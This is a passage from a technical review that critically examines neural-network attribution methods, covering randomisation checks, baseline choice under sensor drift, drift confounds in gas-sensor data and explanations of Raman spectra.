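$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_i| = c\,x_i$$

where $c$ is the same for every pixel. The average map is a copy of the image. If a watermark brightens a pixel from 0.45 to 0.9, its average score doubles, although no network has learned anything about watermarks. In *Feature salience*, the raw-image control plays the part of this linear blank. Convolutional networks with random weights would have been a closer match for the trained ones, but the study did not include any.

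Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the use of such checks to rank methods. One of their objections is that the usual similarity scores reward noise. Suppose that a method's maps for the trained and the random network share the same edges, with a variance of 1, and that each map also has its own random noise with variance $v$. The correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + v}$$

With $v = 0.25$, the correlation is 0.8 and it seems that the method does not depend on the weights. Raising $v$ to 9 lowers the correlation to 0.1 and makes the method seem to depend on them, although only the noise has changed. A method that returned pure noise would therefore pass this test perfectly.

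Their other objection concerns the order of randomisation. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and those responses still tend to have a large effect on the output, so a faithful map should change only in part. The check remains useful for rejecting a method whose maps do not change even when all the weights are random, but it is little help in ranking the other methods.

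*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of the brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues say that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar artefacts.

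They propose to choose a statistic $T$ that measures how good an explanation is, calculate it for the trained network, and repeat the procedure on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The numerator of the p-value is one plus the number of randomised networks that do at least as well as the trained one. For attributions, the suggested measure of performance is the correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions. If this correlation is 0.6 for the trained network, and four of 99 randomised networks reach 0.6 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05.

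So far they have tried the test only on probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, those on the middle layers passed the test.

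Twenty copies are too few for strong conclusions. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. The test also has to correct for checking all 12 layers of this version of BERT, or it risks false positives like those in the salmon study. A simple correction requires a p-value of at most about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random copies.

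In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which was on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Méloux and colleagues themselves call eliminating such artefacts "a very low bar". They see a deeper problem in that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and they want researchers to report uncertainty for explanations as they would for any other estimate.

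Random weights are also the wrong comparison for an engineer who suspects a watermark, because a method could easily distinguish trained networks from random ones and still highlight the watermark in every trained network. A better comparison is with the 25 balanced networks in the watermark study. This would allow a p-value as low as 1/26, or 0.038, for each confounded network, but the paper's tables give only averages over several networks.

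## What happens to attributions when a sensor drifts?

How attributions should change when a sensor drifts depends on what the network does with the drift. Suppose a model with two gas-sensor channels computes $2x_1 + x_2$, so it returns 10 for readings of (3, 4). If the first channel drifts upwards by 5, the readings become (8, 4) and the model returns 20, although the gas is the same. Faithful attribution scores should then change, because the drift changed the output. If an engineer recalibrates the model so that it returns 10 again, there is a good case that the scores should return to their original values. If the drift correlated with the label in the training data, the network may have learned to use it as evidence. Faithful scores should then show the drift's influence, which is hard when drift and gas affect the same channels.

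### Drift that the network compensates

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned recalibration into a test. Each unit in the first layer of a network computes

$$z = w^\top x + b$$

where $w$ contains the unit's weights and $b$ is a constant called the bias. A second network receives the same inputs with a constant vector $m$ added, and its bias is $b - w^\top m$. Its units therefore compute

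$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b = z$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks always give the same output. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should also give both networks the same scores, a requirement they call input invariance.

In the example, $w = (2, 1)$, $x = (3, 4)$ and $m = (5, 0)$. Recalibration changes the bias from 0 to −10, so the model returns 16 + 4 − 10 = 10. The gradient stays at (2, 1), but gradient times input moves from (6, 4) to (16, 4), as if the first channel had become much more important. The new scores add up to 20, twice the model's output, because recalibration changes only the bias, which gradient times input leaves out.

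The test used handwritten digits and a fully connected network of three layers. One version of the network received pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The other received the same values minus 1, so they ran from −1 to 0. Both versions were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both, while gradient times input and LRP did not. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's maps, gave the same maps for both versions exactly when that method did.

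Integrated gradients passed with a black picture as its baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros. Because the second network satisfies $f_2(u) = f_1(u - m)$, moving the baseline $x'$ by $m$ as well gives

$$\big[(x_i + m_i) - (x'_i + m_i)\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_2\big(x' + m + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_1\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

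The right-hand side is the original score. If the baseline does not shift with the pixels, the factor in front becomes $x_i + m_i - x'_i$ and the path starts from a different image. The black baseline did shift with them because the researchers filled it with the smallest value in the dataset, which was 0 before the shift and −1 after it.

That only works when every pixel shifts by the same amount. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every digit instead, integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. They even chose a shift that would draw a picture of their own. To make gradient times input return a desired map $\hat{s}$ for one particular digit, they solved for

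$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1(x) / \partial x} - x$$

and limited the result to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. With a drawing of a cat as $\hat{s}$, the maps for that digit showed a cat, although the network classified it exactly as before. PatternAttribution did not show the cat, because it calculates its reference point from the covariance between inputs and outputs, which does not change when someone adds a constant.

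### Should the baseline move with the sensor?

One defence of integrated gradients is that these failures come from the wrong baseline. In the second digit network, a vector of zeros is a white picture instead of a black one, so the two maps compare the digit with different pictures. (Inverting the pixel values in *Feature salience* had the same effect.) The scores (16, 4) for the recalibrated gas model are also correct for a baseline of (0, 0), since they add up to the difference between the model's output of 10 and its output of −10 at that baseline. But a channel that has drifted by 5 reads 5 in clean air. With a baseline of (5, 0), integrated gradients gives (6, 4) again.

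The reply is correct, but the engineer still has to find $m$. She can't use one smallest value for all channels, because channels drift by different amounts. If the second channel still reads 0 in clean air, the smallest value overall is still 0, and the scores are (16, 4) again. She has to measure each channel in clean air and repeat the measurement each time the sensor drifts. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would make many of the methods work again, but wouldn't protect them against every kind of transformation.

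A change in sensitivity is one such transformation, and it reverses the results of the test. Suppose the first channel starts to read 6 instead of 3 for the same gas, and the engineer recalibrates by halving its weight. The output is still 10 and gradient times input is still (6, 4), but the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1). A method that passes the test for an offset can therefore fail it for a change in sensitivity, and real sensors can drift in both ways.

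Some systems compensate for drift without recalibration. One example is the sensor with a reference channel, whose scores changed with the drift when the baseline was zero. If the baseline instead follows the drift from (2, 2) to (4, 4), a signal of 3 gets scores of (3, 0) both times. These scores are stable and assign the whole signal to the channel that carries it. But, as with Pattern, the reference channel gets a score of zero, although the model needs it to compensate for the drift.

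The same question arises with SHAP's background data, the examples that supply values for missing features. In a linear model, a channel's score is its weight times the difference between its reading and the background average. If the first channel has a weight of 2 and a background average of 1, a reading of 3 scores 4. After a drift of 5, the reading of 8 scores 14 against the old background and 4 against a new one with an average of 6. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) introduces a version of SHAP that scores groups of channels over stretches of time. It tested the effect of the background by keeping one test sample from each of four time-series datasets and changing only the background set, ten times. Kernel SHAP's scores varied the most, while the new method's scores stayed very similar. Group scores don't show changes that cancel out within a group, so some of that stability comes from showing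 less detail.

### Drift that moves the output

Without recalibration, the model in the example returns 20 for the drifted readings. Gradient times input is again (16, 4), but now these scores are right, because the output rose by 10 and the whole increase appears in the score of the channel that drifted. An engineer who sees the scores change therefore has to check whether the output also changed before blaming the attribution method.

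She could also use such changes to find faulty sensors. Seifi, Schober and colleagues tried this in *Detection of Sensor-To-Sensor Variations Using Explainable AI* (2023), with simulated graphene gas sensors that all measured the same ozone concentrations. From each sensor's signal they extracted features such as the relative resistance, its slope and the distortion of its waveform, and they trained a small recurrent network (a GRU with 40 units) to estimate the ozone concentration. For each sensor they averaged each feature's absolute SHAP scores over time, and flagged sensors whose averages differed from the others.

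In the test data, five sensors deviated from normal by between 5% and 30%. The Euclidean distance between the sensors' averages clearly revealed deviations above 10%. The sensor that deviated by 5% was harder to find because its total distance from the others nearly matched that of one normal sensor. The researchers separated the two only by adding two more measures of similarity. They knew which sensors they had altered, so it is unclear whether someone without that knowledge would have combined the measures the same way.

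They also used the method to clean training data. Removing the deviating sensors reduced the average error on test data from 6.0 to 4.4 parts per billion for designed ozone profiles, and from 9.5 to 8.8 for realistic ones. Removing the same number of normal sensors would have shown how much of the reduction came from choosing the right sensors.

Seifi and colleagues do not report whether comparing the raw signals would have worked as well. There is reason to think that it might. For a model that only adds and subtracts, the average absolute SHAP score of feature $i$ over $T$ time steps is

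$$I_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big|w_i\,(x_i(t) - \mu_i)\big| = |w_i| \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big|x_i(t) - \mu_i\big|$$

where $\mu_i$ is the background average. This is a property of the raw signal multiplied by the feature's weight. The network contributes only the weights, which make a deviation count for more if it affects the output. That helps an engineer who wants to know which faults will spoil her predictions, but it can hide a fault in a feature that the network hardly uses. Since all the simulated sensors measured the same gas, she could also compare the network's outputs for the different sensors, which should agree. The GRU is not linear, so the formula is only a guide to what SHAP does there.

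The formula also suggests that the method could miss an offset. Suppose a feature alternates between −1 and +1 around a background average of zero, so that its average distance from the background is 1. If it drifts upwards by 0.5, it alternates between −0.5 and 1.5, and the average distance is still 1. The average of the raw signal would reveal the drift, because it moves from 0 to 0.5. The experiment could not show this weakness because the researchers changed the sensors' sensitivity rather than adding an offset. They also compared different sensors, not the same sensor at different times.

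Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, attribute the drift itself instead of the input. For each drifted sample they estimate what it would have looked like before the drift, using optimal transport, a technique that matches two sets of samples at the lowest total cost. They then calculate Shapley values for the change from the old version to the new one. If $x$ is the drifted sample and $\tilde{x}$ its estimated original, the value of a set of features $S$ is the model's output when only those features have drifted:

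$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, \tilde{x}_{N \setminus S})$$

In the example, the change from (3, 4) to (8, 4) gives scores of (10, 0), which add up to the error in the output. For the sensor with a reference channel, the change from (5, 2) to (7, 4) gives (2, −2). These scores show that both channels have drifted and, because they sum to zero, that the drift cancels. The full method applies the same calculation to an estimate of the model's loss, so it needs no labels for the new data. In experiments on images, audio and tabular data, it did better than several alternatives.

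How well the old and new samples are matched limits how good the scores can be. If ozone levels rise in summer while the sensor drifts, both changes affect the new readings, and we cannot tell from the samples alone how much of the difference is due to drift. Regular measurements of a known gas would let us separate the two.

### Steady scores and unsteady ones

Amazon and Google sell monitoring tools that treat a change in attributions as a sign that a model may be getting worse. Decker and colleagues object that it is unclear when this sign is reliable. Recent studies have examined its reliability for data drift in general, often without involving a sensor or a neural network.

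Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested random forests and XGBoost models on tables about crime, credit and household spending, and on one synthetic dataset. They altered the test data either by adding random noise to the features or by multiplying each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifting it up or down. They then checked whether TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, still ranked the same features highest. It often did, even though a separate drift detector had flagged drift. They conclude that attributions can look misleadingly stable while a model's reliability collapses.

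Their results mostly don't support so strong a claim. With random noise in the spending data, the random forest's AUROC went from 0.8700 to 0.8699 and the ranking of the top five features did not change. The model had compensated for the drift, so stable scores were the correct result. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in five of the 20 experiments with disturbed data, and the top five features kept their order in only two of those. Even in these two, the attributions may still have been correct, because a fixed model can use the same features as before and make worse predictions when those features become noisy.

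In a more worrying experiment, disturbing age and race in data on criminal reoffending raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the change. But SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so a large rise in positive predictions should usually appear somewhere in the signed scores. A list of the five largest absolute scores discards that information.

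Zafar and colleagues recommend combining TreeSHAP with drift detectors and a decision tree that imitates the model. Their combined alarm went off in all 22 tests, including those in which the model performed as well as before. None of the tests used undisturbed data, so the study does not show the alarm's false positive rate. The researchers say tests on such data are still needed.

Stability on its own is a poor measure of quality, as Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, make clear. This study does use neural networks and sensor data, including brain recordings (EEG), measurements of human activity and electricity loads. They define a reliability index

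$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanation after some small change, such as added noise or the next time step. An explanation that never changes has $\Delta = 0$ and a perfect score of 1, whatever the network does. The researchers therefore call reliability necessary but not sufficient.

Sengupta and colleagues' results over time show that a high index can mean little, because random scores did better than integrated gradients on all three datasets. On the EEG data, integrated gradients had a $\Delta$ of 0.0236 between successive time steps, which gives an index of 0.977, while random scores had a $\Delta$ of 0.0042 and an index of 0.996. The figures also need checking, because the main results include a negative distance for SHAP on the activity data. The paper defines a version of the index for shifts in the data,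 but the main results do not include it, so they leave open what happens to these attributions when a sensor drifts.

Even "necessary" is too strong when drift changes the output. In the gas example, if the scores stayed at (6, 4) while the output rose from 10 to 20, they would be perfectly reliable by this index but would hide the fault.

A better approach is to change the features that an explanation ranks highest. Ozechi (2026) did this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, but with card payments instead of sensor data and an Isolation Forest instead of a neural network. An Isolation Forest is a collection of random decision trees that detects unusual records. Ozechi replaced the five highest-scoring features of each payment with typical values from the training data and measured how much the model's output changed. This effect fell by 9.1%, from 0.0349 to 0.0317, between the first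 and last of four later periods. Ozechi interprets the fall as a loss of fidelity, but the model may react less to any five features in the later data. Finding the largest effect that replacing any five features could have had in each period would distinguish these two possibilities.

He also tested what happens when engineers update the model but keep the old explanations. Replacing the features ranked highest by the old explanations affected the new model 72% to 77% as much as replacing those ranked highest by new explanations. This was about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features. The gap between old and new explanations did not grow over the four periods. He recommends computing new explanations after every update.

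Retraining is a common response to drift, and in neural networks it can change the attributions far more than this. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained networks with five layers of 50 units on three tabular datasets, then retrained them from the same random starting weights after a small shift in the data. They shifted the life expectancy data by adding later years, and the credit application and income data by adding slight noise. The table shows how often the old and new networks agreed completely on the five highest-scoring features and their signs.

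| Method | Life expectancy | Credit | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3% | 1% | 38% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| LIME | 6% | 7% | 84% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5% | 9% | 32% |

Agreement is much easier on the income data because they have only six features. An engineer who retrains her network after a sensor has drifted may see very different gradients even if the drift caused little of the change. SmoothGrad's averaging avoids most of this change, but agreement between two maps does not show that either is faithful.

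Meyer and colleagues found that networks gave more stable gradients when training penalised large weights more heavily. On the life expectancy data, the average change in the gradient fell from 0.295 without a penalty to 0.003 with the strongest one. Part of this drop may occur simply because smaller weights tend to produce smaller gradients, which cannot differ by much. The researchers also advise continuing to train the old network instead of starting again.

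### Drift that went with the label

In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published 18,000 recordings from 72 metal-oxide gas sensors in a wind tunnel. Over 16 months, they had exposed the sensors to ten gases, including ammonia, methane and butanol. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. The dataset became a standard benchmark, and at least 17 publications used it to test programs that identify gases.

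*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) used the recording times in the file names to show that Vergara and colleagues had recorded the gases in batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. Because the sensors drifted over those months, their readings in clean air differed from batch to batch and therefore correlated with the gas being recorded.

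To measure how much the drift revealed about the gas, Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on the readings from a tenth of a second at a time. They used seven sensors on one board and trained on a random 80% of the recordings. With readings from the first tenth of a second, 20 seconds before any gas was released, the classifier correctly identified the gas in 94.3% of the remaining recordings, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

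The usual remedy is to subtract each sensor's starting value from the rest of its recording. This necessarily reduced accuracy to chance in the first tenth of a second, because the subtraction leaves hardly anything of those readings. But accuracy was clearly above chance after five seconds, when there was still no gas. The sensors also drift within a recording, and the shape of this short-term drift differed between batches. Accuracy reached about 80% at 35 seconds and nearly 100% at 40 seconds, by which time the gas had probably reached the sensors.

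The researchers then looked for the part of the data that drift affected least. They kept three gases that Vergara and colleagues had recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), dropped the sensor that drifted most and chose a steadier board.

| Data | Before the gas was released | After the gas reached the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gases, raw readings | 94.3% at the start | 100% |
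| Ten gases, starting value subtracted | Chance at the start, clearly above it after 5 seconds | Nearly 100% |
| Three gases, raw readings | About 75% | Hardly higher |
| Three gases, starting value subtracted | Slightly above chance (33.3%) | Slightly above 60% |

Only the result in the last row suggests a classifier that detects gas. Its accuracy is far below the nearly perfect results on the full data, although three gases should be easier to tell apart than ten. Some of the drop may instead come from the steadier board's position to one side of the gas stream, where it probably received less gas. The experiments show that the drift was enough to identify the gas, so earlier studies probably overestimated their accuracy, but this doesn't establish that any particular network in those studies used the drift.

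### Could attributions have revealed the drift?

Dennler and colleagues did not test any attribution methods. Scores for each sensor would probably not have separated drift from the gas response, because both reach the network through the same channels. Suppose a sensor reads 12 in two recordings, once because it starts at 10 and the gas adds 2, and once because it starts at 4 and the gas adds 8. With a weight of 1, gradient times input is 12 in both cases, so the score doesn't show how much of the reading comes from the gas.

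Such scores could even have reassured the experimenters. The sensor that drifted most was a model its manufacturer sells for detecting air pollutants such as ammonia. A chemist would have found a high score for it plausible, even if the network had used only the sensor's drift.

Scores over time are more promising. If a network receives the whole recording, an attribution method can score each second separately. The first 20 seconds contain drift but no gas, so they serve as a blank. They make up 7.7% of the recording, so if half of the total attribution fell on them, the engineer would have good reason to suspect that the network was relying on drift.

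However, a network may use those seconds legitimately, by subtracting the clean-air readings from the later ones, just as the two-channel model subtracts its reference channel. A faithful method would then give the first 20 seconds a large score. To distinguish the two cases, she can add the same constant to an entire recording. The output will change if the network identifies gases by the starting level, but not if it subtracts that level. She should repeat the test with a slow upward slope, because short-term drift also revealed which gas was present.

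A network with a low attribution score for the first 20 seconds may still be using the drift. The drift continues after the gas arrives, so the network can use it at second 100 and ignore the beginning. A complete recording of clean air would be a better blank, because a network that confidently identified a gas in it would have to be using something other than gas.

She can also measure the network's reliance on drift directly by swapping the drift between recordings. She subtracts the clean-air level from each ammonia recording and adds the level from the days when the team recorded butanol. The reliance score is the share of ammonia recordings that the network then classifies as butanol. This method assumes that a sensor's response to gas adds to its clean-air reading. If the response also grows or shrinks with that reading, the edited recordings will look unlike any real ones, and the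 network may react to that difference instead of the drift.

Better recordings would make most of this analysis unnecessary. Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and presenting the gases in a mixed order. Where that is impractical, they suggest recording several separate batches of each gas. An engineer can then train a network on some batches and test it on the others. If the network has learned the drift, its accuracy will fall on the test batches, which reveals the problem without an attribution map.

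## Can attributions tell real peaks from instrument artefacts in spectra?

Attribution methods can find the peaks that define a class in simulated spectra, although their maps often highlight much else. It is still unclear whether they can show that a network relies on an instrument artefact. The main experiments added artefacts to the spectra but did not link them to the label, so the artefacts could not help the networks predict it.

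Spectra suit such tests because chemists know where the informative peaks should be. A Raman spectrometer shines a laser on a sample and measures how much energy the scattered light has gained or lost. The spectrum shows the light's intensity at each energy shift, expressed as a wavenumber (cm⁻¹). Each type of chemical bond vibrates at characteristic frequencies and so produces peaks at known positions. The double bonds in cooking oil, for example, produce one near 1656 cm⁻¹. The nuisances also follow known physics. Fluorescence adds a broad, sloping background, a badly calibrated spectrometer shifts the peaks sideways, and a cosmic ray that hits the detector leaves a false peak. An experimenter can therefore simulate a spectrum as

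$$x(\nu) = b(\nu) + \sum_k A_k \exp\left(-\frac{(\nu - \mu_k - \delta)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right) + \varepsilon(\nu)$$

where $b(\nu)$ is the baseline at wavenumber $\nu$, and $A_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the height, position and width of peak $k$. The shift is $\delta$ and the noise is $\varepsilon(\nu)$. She can change one nuisance and leave everything else as it was.

### SpecReX on simulated spectra

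In *SpecReX*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025) used simulated Raman spectra to test their own attribution method. SpecReX flattens parts of a spectrum and checks whether the network still predicts the same class. It then searches within the smallest part that was enough for the prediction, until no smaller part is enough or the pieces become too small. To flatten a part, it draws a line between the two ends and adds a little noise, because a run of zeros would look like a detector fault.

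The researchers made three datasets. One peak defines each class in the first dataset, and two do in the second. Both also contain an uninformative peak at a random position. In the third, each class has 18 peaks, only one of which distinguishes it. Every dataset includes another class of spectra that lack one or all of the defining peaks, so the network has to learn those peaks. The simulated spectra also have noise and a smooth baseline drawn through five random points. The networks combined convolutional and LSTM layers and trained on 10,000 spectra per class.

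To compare SpecReX with three versions of SHAP, the researchers counted the peaks in each method's maps.

| Dataset | Defining peaks (cm⁻¹) | SpecReX | Kernel SHAP | Gradient SHAP | DeepLIFT SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single peak, class 0 | 250 | 2.2 | 284.8 | 281.9 | 276.5 |
| Single peak, class 1 | 750 | 1.8 | 282.6 | 280.6 | 277.4 |
| Double peak, class 0 | 250 and 750 | 22.6 | 281.5 | 281.4 | 279.4 |
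| Double peak, class 1 | 150 and 650 | 5.5 | 282.6 | 281.1 | 279.0 |
| Complex, class 0 | 370 | 1.1 | 600.6 | 582.1 | 582.8 |
| Complex, class 1 | 1100 | 10.7 | 599.3 | 581.7 | 583.7 |

SpecReX's maps were much sparser, but the peak counts don't show whether they highlighted the right wavenumbers. A method that highlighted one wavenumber at random would score 1, better than any value in the table. The counts also make SHAP's maps look noisier than they are, because a faint peak counts as much as a strong one. In a series of independent random numbers, about one in three is higher than both its neighbours, so a map of 900 wavenumbers with very faint noise would have about 300 peaks, even if nearly all the attribution fell on the right wavenumber.

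The example maps are better evidence. In them, SpecReX highlighted the defining peaks and ignored the random one. The SHAP variants could also find the defining peaks but surrounded them with noise. However, the researchers selected these examples and did not report how much attribution the random peak received across the test set.

It is also uncertain what the networks had learned. Accuracy was 100% on the double-peak data but only about 83% on the other two datasets. With three classes of equal size, a network could reach 83% by recognising two classes perfectly and misclassifying half of the third. Blake and colleagues find the clean maps from these weaker networks reassuring, but they did not measure whether the networks ignored the random peak.

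### From simulated spectra to tissue

Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*, tested a newer version of SpecReX on more realistic data. The method gives each interval of the spectrum a responsibility of

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other intervals that must stay intact alongside it to preserve the prediction. An interval that is enough by itself scores 1. If the network needs all four quarters of a spectrum, each scores ¼.

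The researchers first combined spectra of pure substances such as collagen and lactate, shifted them randomly by up to 5 cm⁻¹, and added one, two or three artificial peaks to define the classes. A small convolutional network classified these spectra with 99.9% accuracy. The share of attribution that fell on the artificial peaks was 0.56 for SpecReX, 0.26 for the best version of SHAP and 0.01 for Grad-CAM.

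SpecReX's result depended heavily on how it filled the gaps. The share was 0.56 with a smooth curve, 0.44 with a straight line, 0.22 with the mean and 0.09 with the minimum value. The researchers also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. If a SHAP map runs from −1 to 1, this raises an irrelevant wavenumber's score from 0 to 0.5. SpecReX has no negative scores, so its comparison with SHAP is fair only if the researchers removed the signs from SHAP's scores before rescaling.

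Tests that altered the spectra gave mixed results. Removing the wavenumbers that SHAP ranked highest lowered the network's performance by up to 0.17, compared with 0.02 for SpecReX's ranking. SpecReX's drop may be smaller because it highlights so little that a network can still recognise a class by its remaining peaks. When the researchers added wavenumbers in rank order, SpecReX scored 0.70 and SHAP at most 0.25.

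They then recorded 16,107 Raman spectra from real mixtures, half of which contained DNA. A network classified spectra as DNA, no DNA or junk with 93.3% accuracy. All three attribution methods highlighted regions near known DNA peaks, but the regions differed between methods. SHAP's highest score was at 1002 cm⁻¹ for mixtures with DNA and at 1001 cm⁻¹ for those without, so the researchers thought the network might be using a small shift in a peak. Every mixture contained phenylalanine, which has a strong peak near 1003 cm⁻¹, so the network may not have detected DNA directly. A small calibration error would also shift a peak. To test whether such an error could mislead the network, one could shift whole spectra by 1 cm⁻¹ and count how many predictions change.

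The oesophageal data came from three Raman spectrometers. Two networks learned to distinguish healthy tissue from cancer and advanced precancer using data from two of the instruments, and reached 89.7% and 81.5% accuracy on the third. This is a useful check for artefacts specific to one instrument, but it tests accuracy rather than attributions. The attribution maps highlighted different regions for the two networks, and the researchers did not use known chemistry to check which regions were right. They conclude that the networks learned different strategies. Retraining each design with other random seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the design.

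For oral tissue, the researchers used infrared absorption (FTIR) spectra and a linear model instead of a neural network. SpecReX, SHAP and a standard importance score for linear models agreed most clearly on the region from 1054 to 1062 cm⁻¹. Earlier work had associated this region with carbohydrates and phosphates implicated in oral cancer, so the maps fit known chemistry. But when the researchers masked the highest-ranked regions and retrained the model, it was as accurate as when they masked random regions. Other parts of the spectrum evidently contained the same information, so this test doesn't show whether the original model used the highlighted band.

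Blake and colleagues say that the tissue data contain no reference for the attributions. They lacked one for the biology of the disease, but they could have checked faithfulness against a linear model's coefficients, which show exactly how that model's output responds to each wavenumber. They also inserted and deleted wavenumbers without retraining, but these tests score a whole ranking of wavenumbers. They did not change the 1054–1062 cm⁻¹ band alone and count how many diagnoses switched.

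### Why neighbouring wavelengths cause trouble

A peak covers many neighbouring wavenumbers, whose intensities rise and fall together. Suppose two of them record the peak's height $s$ with a little independent noise:

$$x_1 = s + e_1, \qquad x_2 = s + e_2$$

If $s$ has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.01, four different models recover $s$ almost perfectly.

| Model | Gradient | Typical error |
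|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 0.010 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0.010 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (½, ½) | 0.007 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | (3, −2) | 0.036 |

A faithful attribution can therefore spread over the band, sit on one edge or change sign within it, with little effect on accuracy. *Explainable AI-Based Feature Selection Approaches for Raman Spectroscopy* warns that highlighted wavenumbers may only partly represent a class. In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025), a transformer learned to predict the height of one of three simulated peaks. Its attention scores were centred on the right position, but neither they nor the Shapley values reproduced the peak's width.

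Contreras, Winterfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Zones-Based SHAP/LIME*, describe opposite signs in a network that identifies cooking oils. For one spectrum of sesame oil, SHAP gave a large positive score at 1661 cm⁻¹ and large negative scores at 1658 and 1664. They consider such patterns implausible, but a model could have a good reason to compute

$$-x(1658) + 2x(1661) - x(1664)$$

A sloping baseline $a + c\nu$ contributes zero to this sum because the outer wavenumbers cancel it, as the reference channel cancels drift in the two-channel sensor. The negative scores at those wavenumbers would then be faithful. The researchers had already corrected the baseline, which makes this explanation less likely. The signs may also be errors, since DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to equally important pixels in the hand-made network of Zhang and colleagues. Adding a slope to the spectrum would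 show whether it changes the network's output.

Distant peaks can be correlated too. In *SPEAR*, Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers on X-ray diffraction patterns to predict the position of the second peak, and both were accurate. The ordinary transformer's attention and SHAP scores were spread over nearly all the large peaks. The other transformer's training penalised abrupt changes in attention between neighbouring positions and controlled how concentrated attention was, and its scores fell mainly on the second peak. The researchers treat the spread-out scores as a poor explanation. But peaks in these materials shift together as the composition changes, so the ordinary transformer may have used all of them, and both transformers' scores may correctly show which peaks they used.

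### Scoring whole zones

One response is to score bands instead of single wavenumbers. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for spectroscopy data*, Contreras and Bocklitz (2024) reviewed 21 studies, found that all the methods came from image or multivariate analysis, and recommended paying more attention to bands. Contreras and colleagues' zone-based SHAP cuts the spectrum into zones at the valleys between peaks, replaces whole zones with the same zones from other spectra, and computes one Shapley value per zone.

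For the sesame oil spectrum, the 575 wavenumbers outside the nine highest-scoring ones accounted for 57% or 66% of the change in output, depending on the version of SHAP. The 13 zones outside the nine highest-scoring ones accounted for only 11%. Much of this improvement comes from nine being 41% of the zones but only 1.5% of the wavenumbers.

Grouping removes the confusing alternation of signs and makes the altered spectra more realistic, but it discards detail that an engineer needs to find artefacts. If a cosmic ray leaves a spike at 1670 cm⁻¹, in the same zone as the double-bond peak, the spike and the peak share a single score.

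Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model Explainer*, let experts draw the zones. Their method, SMX, summarises each zone by a single number and forms rules such as "the iron zone is above this threshold". For the set $S$ of samples that satisfy a rule, it replaces the zone with its median values and measures the change in the model's output $\hat{y}$:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{1}{d_m\,|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \big|\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{replaced}}\big|$$

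Here $d_m$ is the number of wavelengths or energies in the zone. SMX repeats this on random subsamples and combines the rankings. It can also convert each threshold back into a spectrum for comparison with real measurements.

Dividing by $d_m$ stops wide zones from ranking highly just because their many small effects add up, but it can hide a broad artefact. If replacing a background zone of 200 values changes the output by 0.4, the zone's impact is 0.002. A peak zone of 20 values that changes the output by 0.1 has an impact of 0.005, so it ranks higher even though the model relies on it less in total.

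### Which artefacts researchers have tested

The most direct evidence is for the false peak at a random position, and it comes from the example maps in the 2025 *SpecReX* paper. The simulated data also included baselines in that paper and wavenumber shifts in the 2026 one, but the researchers did not compare attributions with and without these artefacts. SMX's synthetic benchmark contains noise and a peak that barely differs between the classes, but no instrument artefact.

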